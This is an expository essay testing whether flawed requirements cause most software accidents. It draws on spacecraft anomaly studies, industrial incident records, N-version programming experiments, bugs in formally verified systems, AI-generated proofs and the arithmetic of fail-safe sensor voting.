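This mostly supports Leveson. But if missing requirements account for nearly half of that group, the rest must include many cases in which the requirement existed and somebody misunderstood it. Those cases point to a flawed requirement only if its wording was vague enough to mislead a careful programmer. Vague specifications were still a problem, since they were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults.

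The errors also never caused an accident, because the testers caught them. Accidents come from the errors that testers miss, which may be a very different mixture. Suppose a new program contains 100 dangerous errors, 80 of them slips in the code and 20 flaws in the requirements. Testers who check the program against its specification might find 95 per cent of the slips but only 10 per cent of the flaws, because a program that follows a bad specification passes. That leaves 4 slips and 18 flaws. Flaws in the requirements would be a fifth of the original errors but about four fifths of the remaining ones. If real projects work like this, Leveson could be right about accidents even if most dangerous errors are coding slips.

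### What went wrong after launch

Records from spacecraft in flight come closer to the errors that testers miss. Lutz and Mikulski (2003), in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined reports from seven missions, among them Galileo, the Saturn probe Cassini and the Mars Polar Lander. Operators file such a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, whether or not anything is broken. Lutz and Mikulski took the 189 most critical reports. In 145 cases the engineers responded by changing procedures, documents, software on the ground or something else outside the spacecraft's own software. The other 44 concerned the flight software:

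| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Correction to the code only | 15 |
| Correction to the design logic | 9 |
| New requirement, to handle a rare event | 7 |
| New requirement, to compensate for hardware | 4 |
| Correction of an earlier faulty patch | 2 |
| Use of an existing emergency command | 1 |
| Fix that the project decided not to make | 1 |
| Not yet classified | 5 |

Lutz and Mikulski found it surprising that the engineers rarely changed a requirement because it had been wrong. In all eleven cases that affected requirements, the engineers added a new one. They did so after one spacecraft lost track of its position when drifting debris interfered with its view, and after the computer on another restarted because a unit and its backup had both failed, making a queue of messages overflow. Other cases involved a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned and an antenna that caused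 noise in some nearby sensors.

The surprise weakens Leveson's claim less than it seems to. She counts a requirement that leaves out a dangerous situation as flawed, so the seven rare events support her claim, and Lutz and Mikulski themselves write that incomplete requirements caused anomalies. The four hardware cases are weaker support, because the engineers who wrote the original requirements could hardly have specified a response to every panel that might get damaged, and in some of these cases a part had failed.

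The rest of the table supports her claim less well. Only 11 of the 44 responses added a requirement (28 per cent of the 39 that were classified), while 24 corrected code or design, so on a plain reading "most" is false for these spacecraft.

However, the table records what the engineers changed, which may not be what caused the trouble. Lutz and Mikulski make this point about hardware failures that engineers worked around by rewriting software, but it applies to code as well. Their examples of code-only corrections include adjusting a time limit and fixing a program that reset a component to "on" instead of "off". The reset was probably a programmer's mistake, but the published examples don't show whether the programmer chose the original time limit or took it from the specification.

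*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, compares the same 189 reports with 326 from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report separately, then settled their disagreements. Of the 160 test reports that led to changes in the flight software, 35 (22 per cent) involved a missing or incomplete requirement, compared with 25 per cent after launch.

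If testing removed coding errors and left requirements flaws behind, the second figure should be much higher than the first. The comparison is rough, since the spacecraft were different and the test reports covered errors of every severity, but it shows no sign of the pattern in the invented example. Lutz and Mikulski suggest instead that testing was doing a good job of removing requirements errors, because critical anomalies in Lutz's earlier study had mostly involved requirements or interfaces, and few of those found after launch did.

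The two researchers also counted reports in which the software worked correctly but surprised someone. On one mission, the command "deploy" closed an instrument's cover and "stow" opened it. Such confusions made up 27 of the 65 requirements-related reports from testing the rovers and 7 of the 25 from flight. They are hard to place in an argument about whether defects come from requirements or programming, because both were correct. They fit easily into Leveson's control model, as cases in which operators misunderstood the machine.

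Lutz and Mikulski checked the 145 remaining reports to see whether projects had hidden flaws in the flight software by changing something cheaper on the ground. They found only six problems with flight software, none of which would have changed the software's requirements if found earlier.

They found it difficult to see how engineers could have written the missing requirements in advance, because these concerned subtle, rare or unexpected combinations of events. They still recommend putting more effort into imagining failures and unusual situations, because seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events.

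### Control systems in British industry

Spacecraft are unusual machines. The booklet HSE's *Out of control* (2003), from the Health and Safety Executive, covers accidents and near misses with industrial control systems. Its analysis of incidents has not changed since the first edition in 1995. A trade report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

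| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These incidents are more relevant to Leveson's claim than errors caught in testing, because something went wrong in use. Specification is the largest cause, three times as common as design and implementation, but it accounts for less than half of the incidents.

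The sample has two other weaknesses. Not all control systems contain software, so some of the 34 incidents may have nothing to do with it. The HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases that show how obvious defects could have been prevented. Incidents that a better specification would have stopped suit that purpose better than incidents with obscure causes.

"Specification" may also cover more than it seems to. In Jones's earlier account of the same regulator's records, poor specification accounted for only a little over 10 per cent of the reports, and poor "safety integrity", such as missing back-ups, for about another 30 per cent. Together they come close to the booklet's 44 per cent, so the booklet probably counts both as specification. If so, many of its specification errors were failures to require enough protection against broken parts. Those errors would support Leveson's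 claim about requirements, but not her claim about accidents in which no part fails.

### The three per cent figure

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, makes the much stronger claim that bugs, meaning code that doesn't meet its specification, cause only a tiny proportion of the failures that result from software developers' mistakes. It cites a figure of 3 per cent from one study of fatal accidents. It says that by far the largest class of problems comes from errors in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements, followed by poor design for human users.

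The 3 per cent figure comes from a 2001 book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The committee supports its statement about requirements only by saying that it "is well known to software engineers". Under the previous heading, it complains that very little information exists on the most basic questions about software dependability, including how many accidents software causes. The two passages conflict if both are taken literally. The evidence may be good enough to show that bugs cause a minority of deaths, but without reliable accident data nobody can know the share due to each cause.

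The 3% figure for bugs also doesn't imply that the other 97% were requirements errors. The 3% probably comes from MacKenzie's 1994 paper on computer-related accidental deaths. An outline of the paper by the blogger yabrielus (2018) lists headings for physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction, but none for requirements. The 97% would therefore also include deaths caused by broken hardware and confused operators.

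One of the committee's examples does fit Leveson's claim almost perfectly. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered a target's coordinates into a satellite positioning device, noticed that the battery was low, changed it and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so the strike hit the soldier's own side, reportedly killing three soldiers. The reset was a reasonable feature for a navigation aid, and the program carried it out correctly. A requirement that targets be a safe distance from the device would have prevented the deaths.

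The committee's other examples are less clear-cut. In September 2004 a countdown timer in the software of a Californian air traffic control centre reached zero and shut the system down, cutting off all voice contact with aircraft. The backup failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to one another at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the coding error and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a correction arrived, but it did not enforce the order and staff had not followed it.

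Modifying software is another source of defects. The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. In 192 of the 242, almost 80 per cent, somebody had introduced the defect while modifying the software after its original development. The HSE's seven incidents after commissioning also suggest that changes are a source of defects. A bad modification can contain a coding slip, a misunderstood requirement or both, so counting defects by stage of work doesn't settle whether Leveson or her critics are right. It does suggest that the requirements for changes deserve concern too.

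The National Research Council makes one clear exception to its rule, for security vulnerabilities. The overwhelming majority of those reported are mistakes in the code itself. An attacker needs only one such mistake and searches for it, whereas ordinary use may never trigger it. Leveson's claim, whether or not it holds for accidents, therefore doesn't apply to attacks.

### Sixty years of aerospace incidents

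The largest recent collection of this kind is Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, analyses 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused deaths, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a close call. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could find with credible documentation. About two thirds of the incidents involve spacecraft or launch vehicles, and 10 per cent come from outside aerospace, including a Facebook outage.

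| Question | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output? | 47 | 85% |
| Did it fall silent instead? | 8 | 15% |
| Would a reboot have cleared the problem? | 4 | 7% |
| Could extra code have averted it? | 22 | 40% |
| Did the error arise from wrong stored data? | 9 | 16% |
| Was it a traditional programming mistake? | 10 | 18% |
| Was the cause unknowable with reasonable effort? | 9 | 16% |

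(The paper's abstract gives 16 per cent for programming mistakes, but its text and its list of incidents both give 18.)

Silence is much easier for engineers to detect than wrong output. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped responding and restart it. The timer can't detect that a running computer is sending wrong commands, and restarting that computer usually reloads the logic that caused the mistake. Prokop judged that a reboot would have cleared three of the eight silent cases and only one of the 47 with wrong output. That one was the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers. A rounding error in the battery's software grew the longer the system ran, so a restart would have reset it.

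The 40 per cent for missing code is the figure closest to Leveson's claim, but Prokop doubts that all missing code can be counted as missing requirements, because requirements in practice are not nearly detailed enough to call for every piece of code a system needs. In 2007 the navigation and communication systems of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Somebody could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the line, but Prokop asks whether a realistic test, with the aircraft's computers "flying" the actual route, would have been a better way to find the problem.

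Leveson would presumably call this a requirements error, but someone who expects competent programmers to know about the Date Line would call it a programming error.

Prokop's own coding leaves room for similar disagreements. The Mars Polar Lander is down as missing code, which most of its investigators would accept, but other entries are open to challenge:

| Incident | Prokop's coding | A case for another |
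|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Programming mistake, no missing code | The guidance units followed a specification that left out the new rocket's trajectory. Protecting the conversion that overflowed would also have meant adding code. |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Wrong data, not a programming mistake | Investigators blamed a failure to use metric units in coding a file for the ground software. |
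| Radiotherapy overdoses in Panama | Faulty logic, no missing code | The National Research Council notes that the system accepted invalid data without a warning, so a check was missing. |

The share of defects blamed on requirements depends heavily on how the defects are classified. Counting only missing code as a requirements error gives 22 out of 55, or 40 per cent. Counting everything except the ten programming mistakes gives 45 out of 55, or 82 per cent. The larger figure assumes that good requirements would have made the software reject six bad commands from operators and catch the wrong stored data. That is not absurd, but few projects would normally define requirements errors so broadly. Leveson's "most" is true in the upper part of this range, but her "nearly all" would be true only if the ten programming mistakes were also reclassified.

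The fatal incidents count more strongly against Leveson's view, although there are very few of them. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, and Prokop classifies three of those as programming mistakes: the Patriot, an infusion pump, and the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that gave lethal doses when operators typed quickly. Programming mistakes therefore account for 43 per cent of the fatal incidents, compared with 15 per cent of the others (seven of 48), which is the opposite of what the 3 per cent figure suggests. With only seven fatal incidents, reclassifying one would change the first share by 14 points, and Leveson could fairly reply that the Therac-25 had no safeguard to stop a massive overdose whatever the program did.

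Prokop set out to describe how software misbehaved "independent of ultimate root cause", not to test Leveson's claim. The paper points out that in all 55 cases the software arguably performed exactly as programmed, and leaves the question of why people programmed it that way to later research. Prokop's longer companion volume, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), describes each incident, so researchers could apply another rule to the same cases.

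The collection also favours memorable cases, since a software error that a pilot corrects in two seconds may leave no trace.

### Testing for code that isn't there

The dispute over labels matters less when an engineer has to decide how to test a program. Tests written from the specification won't reveal the missing code, whoever should have thought of it, just as they didn't for the Mars Polar Lander. Tests designed to run every line won't reveal it either, because they only run code that exists.

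The standard that governs software on civil aircraft requires tests to cover the code more thoroughly when a failure could be catastrophic than when the software is one level less critical. The National Research Council cites a British comparison of programs certified at the two levels, which found no discernible difference in the anomalies that remained. At both levels, these included many serious, safety-related defects. This is evidence against that kind of testing, and it also shows that dangerous coding errors survive in carefully checked programs. Few seem to have caused accidents, since civil avionics software has an excellent safety record.

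Prokop recommends setting aside part of every test programme for abnormal situations, with real sensors attached and some inputs chosen at random. This is sensible, and something similar happened by accident on the 2001 Mars lander when an engineer pressed a button too early. But nobody has shown how many of the 22 missing pieces of code such tests would have found. Prokop thinks nine of the incidents involved things the project could not reasonably have known beforehand, such as aerodynamic effects that engineers had studied but still misjudged.

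Even that judgement depends on how one classifies the cases. Prokop includes the 737 MAX among the nine, although Boeing's engineers could have foreseen a broken sensor.

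## Experiments and proofs on software correctness

Records of software defects mix flawed requirements with flawed programming, and people disagree about how to classify them. An experimenter can separate the two by giving many programmers the same carefully checked specification and seeing what still goes wrong. Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight did this in the 1980s, although their purpose was to test *N-version programming*. In this method, several people or teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a voter outputs the majority's answer.

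Supporters of the method assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer for one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same input is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, so voting makes failures over 300 times rarer. But some inputs may be so hard that all three versions get them wrong. The table shows the effect of these shared failures making up more of each version's total while the rest stay independent.

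| Share of each version's failures that all three have in common | Failures of one version, per million inputs | Failures of the voting system, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 102 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 501 |

If one failure in ten is shared, voting reduces failures only tenfold. Removing every unshared failure would then lower the system's total failures only from 102 to 100.

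### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program took in radar data, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that another research group ran into when using it.

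Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out mistakes common to several programs. The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 results was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

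Even if the versions failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. If version *i* fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no version fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the versions. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates from the experiment, this is about 126 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The real count was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

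Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a voting group of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a group would have failed on about one.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and programmers at both universities made these shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, so a good specification did not prevent programming errors. This is consistent with Leveson's claim about accidents, because nobody knows which of these faults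 would have harmed anyone. Of the 241 results, 240 were intermediate steps, and a program with one of those wrong could still have made the right decision about the launch.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a leading promoter of N-version programming who later co-wrote the dependability taxonomy, and from his former students. About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

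The critics argued that students working without a prescribed method had written poor programs, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments that had measured failure rates. One of those experiments reported an average failure rate of 27 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent in Knight and Leveson's, though its tests may have included more difficult cases.

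Avižienis and his colleagues had also run an experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares answers, not faults, so two programs with quite different mistakes can still go wrong on the same input, as many of theirs had. Without failure rates, the critics' experiment could not test independence. Of the eleven faults found after acceptance, two were identical, a much higher share than before acceptance.

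Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, objected that if a majority of versions fail in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement and need not pass on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no answer when it should has failed. Such a failure makes a system less reliable but not always less safe. They had themselves described a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the results differed, which delayed trains but didn't endanger them.

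The best answer to the critics was a repeat of the experiment, led by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that wrote the report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as their own experiment. The average failure rate was 0.6 per cent for one version and 0.02 per cent for three voting together, so voting made failures about thirty times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.01 per cent.

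Knight and Leveson warned against relying on voting to reach the extremely low failure rates that aviation regulators demand, about one failure in a billion hours, though they never claimed it was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify assuming that program versions fail independently at such rates. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so it would be hard to observe enough failures even with an enormous number of computers running in parallel.

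Cost was the other obstacle to the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many versions again. But extra versions improve reliability only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and programs written by one model could easily share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students. If three teams programmed the gas heater's control board from its flawed specification, all three versions would vote to withhold the spark.

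### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A test shows that a program gave the right answer for one input, while a *formal proof* can show that it does so for every input. Someone writes the desired behaviour as a mathematical statement, called a specification, then proves in logical steps that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If it accepts the proof, the code satisfies the specification, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. These usually concern the hardware, the operating system and other software that the proof doesn't cover.

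The heater shows why that proviso matters. It would still explode even if an engineer proved that the control board's program follows its specification exactly.

A better proof would try to show that the heater meets its safety constraint, that gas never flows unlit for more than ten seconds. The engineer would have to state how the sensor and the valve behave. If the engineer assumes that the sensor signals only while there is a flame, the proof will succeed but won't apply to the real heater. If the engineer assumes what the sensor's specification allows, a signal that lasts up to sixty seconds after the flame goes out, no proof is possible, and the failed attempt would reveal the design flaw. Proofs can therefore expose bad requirements, but only if somebody states the safety constraint and describes the software's surroundings accurately.

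### Bugs in proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on changes, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. The team found 16 bugs:

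| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer", the unproved code connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. |
| Specification | 2 | A check that was meant to compare two pieces of data repeated the condition before it, so it could never fail. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, the tool that ran it reported that the proof had succeeded. |

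Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistakes in the protocols. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. The proofs seem to have worked very well on the part they covered. But 390 of the sampled bugs were in storage and management tools, which the proved systems mostly lacked. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs were much larger and had many more users.

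All eleven shim-layer bugs came from a mismatch between what the proved code expected and what the code around it did. One system assumed that the network never lost or repeated a message, but sent its messages by a method that can do both. It is debatable whether the shim layer failed in Leveson's sense, because nobody had fully written down what it had to do. The Mars Polar Lander raises the same difficulty. In another case, code generated from the proved program crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind and a function that helped it catch up ran out of memory. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

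The specification bugs were harder to see because the programs worked. One system was designed to carry out each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. Without the feature, a payment requested twice could go through twice. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature.

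More recent proved software has had bugs too. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a developer of formally verified code, and described the dispute that followed in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account of Cryspen's conduct calls for more caution than its bug reports.

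### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

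This goes well beyond testing, since no computer could try every such input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files.

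The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler makes a mistake. They assume a model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers an entire Linux process on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Both projects reduce the amount of unproved software that a user has to trust, the kind of software in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

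A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right, and it covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses. Claude proved that one piece of software, the zlib data-compression code in the Linux kernel, matches its published standard, which is a stronger property than never crashing.

Two kinds of proof would have missed the error in the Mars Polar Lander's landing program, described in an earlier section. The program never crashed, so a proof that it could not crash would have succeeded. So would a proof that it matched its software specification, because the sentence about early sensor data was missing from the specification.

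Engineers trying to prove that the number in Ariane 5's guidance units could never overflow would have failed if they had put no limit on its inputs. But if they had given the proof checker the limit that held for Ariane 4, it would have accepted the proof, and the rocket would still have been lost.

In most of the aerospace incidents that Prokop collected, the software produced wrong output rather than no output. Proofs that software won't crash mainly address loss of output, although memory errors can also cause wrong output.

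### Whether requirements are now the main danger

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs easy to produce and thought the difficulty would move to writing the specification. A language model's mistakes in a proof hardly matter, because the proof checker rejects them and the model tries again. No such checker exists for the specification. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream, but verified systems could still have bugs.

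Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that the bottleneck has moved. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if the difficult part stays difficult, but they cite measurements. In one benchmark, a team asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a data-storage system, and got essentially the one from the paper that introduced the protocol etcd uses. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

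A statement can also be provable only because it assumes something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give a deliberately wrong example: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. A model that translates mathematics into formal language turned this into a statement about whole numbers *x*. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An engineer who assumed something impossible about a valve could prove a reactor safe in the same way.

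As a partial remedy, Fonseca and colleagues suggest damaging the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still passes. Their tool made random changes to three functions in the system with the missing requirement. Depending on the function, it took an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to disable the feature without making the proof fail. This method reveals a gap only when the program does more than its specification requires. If both lack the same safeguard, as on the Polar Lander, the method can't reveal the gap because the program has no safeguard to disable.

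Making proofs easier to produce will probably increase the share of software accidents that come from requirements, even if the number of such accidents stays the same. In Prokop's collection, proving every program against its specification could have prevented at most the ten incidents classed as programming mistakes. Bad commands, wrong stored data and missing safeguards would have remained. Outside software, valves will still stick and mechanics will still fit the wrong part. Requirements can be called the main remaining danger only if the term includes the assumptions about all of these.

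### Looking for failures or for interactions

A proof can check only constraints that someone has thought of, so methods for finding hazards matter more as coding errors become rarer. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, software engineers at the University of Stuttgart, independently tested Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than older methods.

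In one experiment, 21 bachelor's and master's students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They used STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst goes through the parts one by one and asks how each could fail and what would follow. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. STPA led the students to a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took them longer.

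This supports Leveson's view that looking for unsafe control finds things that looking for failures misses. The support is modest because the participants were beginners, and an experienced analyst might get much more out of a fault tree. The experiment also measured requirements on paper, and a longer list doesn't necessarily make a system safer, since some of the extra requirements may have dealt with events that would never happen.

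In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a system for preventing cars from hitting the vehicle ahead and concluded that the results were similar. A case study of one system can't overturn the earlier experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that failure-based methods miss hazards that arise from interactions.

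Failure-based methods such as FMEA can find accidents like these if the analyst defines "failure" broadly. Someone using FMEA on the gas heater could list "signals a flame when there is none" as a sensor failure and would then find the explosion, even though a sensor that does this for sixty seconds meets its specification. STPA includes a step that covers that case directly, whereas an analyst using FMEA has to think of it unprompted. A more informative comparison would give analysts the design of a machine that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and count how many found its cause with each method.

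## Fail-safe states and degraded modes: giving up availability for safety

Once engineers have found a hazard, they have to decide what the machine should do when it comes close to it. Very often it should stop, which gives up some availability for safety. A gas heater designed this way shuts its valve whenever the flame signal is doubtful.

Engineers can estimate fairly well how often a machine will stop unnecessarily, but they find it harder to be sure that stopping is less dangerous than continuing.

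### Names for ways of failing

Avižienis and colleagues have terms for systems whose designers have limited the ways in which they can fail:

- A *fail-stop* system fails only by halting, so that its output no longer changes.
- A *fail-passive* system halts with its output stuck at some value.
- A *fail-silent* system halts by sending nothing at all.
- A *fail-safe* system has only minor failures, whose harm costs about as much as normal service is worth.

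Each definition includes the words "to an acceptable extent", because no real machine fails in only one way. The taxonomy also covers partial failures, in which a system loses some of its functions but still offers others. The system is then in a *degraded mode*, such as slow, limited or emergency service.

The first three terms describe what a machine does, while "fail-safe" describes what happens to people and property as a result, which also depends on the machine's surroundings. The computer at the batch reactor froze its outputs after a fault, much as a fail-passive system would, and the reactor overheated.

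### Machines that cannot simply stop

A train is the classic example of a machine with a safe state, because it can stop at a red signal. A fire in a tunnel is an exception, because the passengers may be safer if the train keeps going until it is out of the tunnel.

A nuclear reactor that has shut down is safe only while other equipment keeps cooling the fuel. The chain reaction can stop within seconds, but the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and needs cooling long afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling.

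An aircraft in flight can't stop safely when something fails, as a train can. Its safe state is on the ground, possibly hours away, so designers make its vital parts *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working after a failure. This takes more equipment than stopping does. A train can use two computers and stop if they disagree, even though the disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. An aircraft needs a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or two pairs of computers, with each pair shutting down if its members disagree. Ariane 5's guidance units were designed to shut down after an error, and when both did so, the rocket had no safe way to stop.

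A machine can also lose its safe state during operation. Early in a take-off run, an aircraft's crew can brake and stop on the runway. Above a certain speed they have to take off, even with an engine on fire.

### How many sensors should agree

Designers of a machine that can stop must choose how much evidence of danger should be enough to stop it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides that accompanies their textbook on safety-critical systems, gives the example of a storage tank with a separate shutdown system to prevent overfilling. When a level sensor signals that the tank is too full, a valve closes the inlet.

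The sensor can fail in two ways. It can give no signal when the tank is too full, a dangerous failure that nobody notices until someone tests the sensor or the tank overflows. Or it can give a signal when the tank is not too full, which causes a false shutdown, or spurious trip. Suppose that each sensor fails dangerously 0.02 times a year and gives a false signal 0.1 times a year, and that staff test it once a year and repair it within eight hours of a false signal.

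The average chance that the system does not respond when needed comes from a short calculation for each arrangement:

- With one sensor, the chance that it has already failed is about 0.02*t* at a time *t* years after the last test. The average over the year is 0.01.
- With two sensors, either of which can close the valve (*one-out-of-two*), both must have failed, which has a chance of (0.02*t*)². The average of *t*² over the year is a third, so the result is 0.0004/3, or about 0.00013.
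- With two sensors that must agree (*two-out-of-two*), one failure is enough to disable the system. The chance is about 0.04*t*, and the average is 0.02.
- With three sensors, any two of which can close the valve (*two-out-of-three*), the system is disabled if any of the three possible pairs has failed. The chance is about 3 × (0.02*t*)², and the average is 0.0004.

The one-out-of-two figure is higher than 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, because the two sensors' probabilities of having failed peak at the same time, just before the yearly test.

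False shutdowns follow the opposite pattern. A single sensor causes 0.1 a year, and a one-out-of-two system causes 0.2, because a false signal from either sensor closes the valve. A two-out-of-two system shuts down falsely only if the second sensor gives a false signal during the eight hours it takes to repair the first. That happens 0.2 × 0.1 × 8/8,760 times a year, or about once in 55,000 years. For a two-out-of-three system, the rate is 0.3 × 0.2 × 8/8,760 a year, or about once in 18,000 years.

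These results match the textbook formulas. For a dangerous failure rate λ and a test interval τ, Lundteigen and Rausand give λτ/2 for one sensor, (λτ)²/3 for one-out-of-two, λτ for two-out-of-two and (λτ)² for two-out-of-three. The formulas are approximations, but at these rates the exact averages differ from them by less than 3 per cent. For false shutdowns, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give *n* times the false-signal rate when any one of *n* sensors can trigger a shutdown alone. Their formula for systems that need sensors to agree also matches the figures above.

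### What the simple formulas leave out

The figure of one false shutdown in 55,000 years is not credible, because the calculation assumes that sensors fail independently. One technician may set all of them wrongly, or a power supply they share may fail. In the taxonomy, these are *common-mode failures*. Reliability engineers often allow for them by assuming that a fixed fraction β of each sensor's failures affects every sensor at once. The table shows the effect of a β of 10 per cent, applied to both kinds of failure.

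| Arrangement | Chance of no shutdown when needed, independent failures | The same, 10% shared | False shutdowns a year, independent failures | The same, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.000018 | 0.01 |
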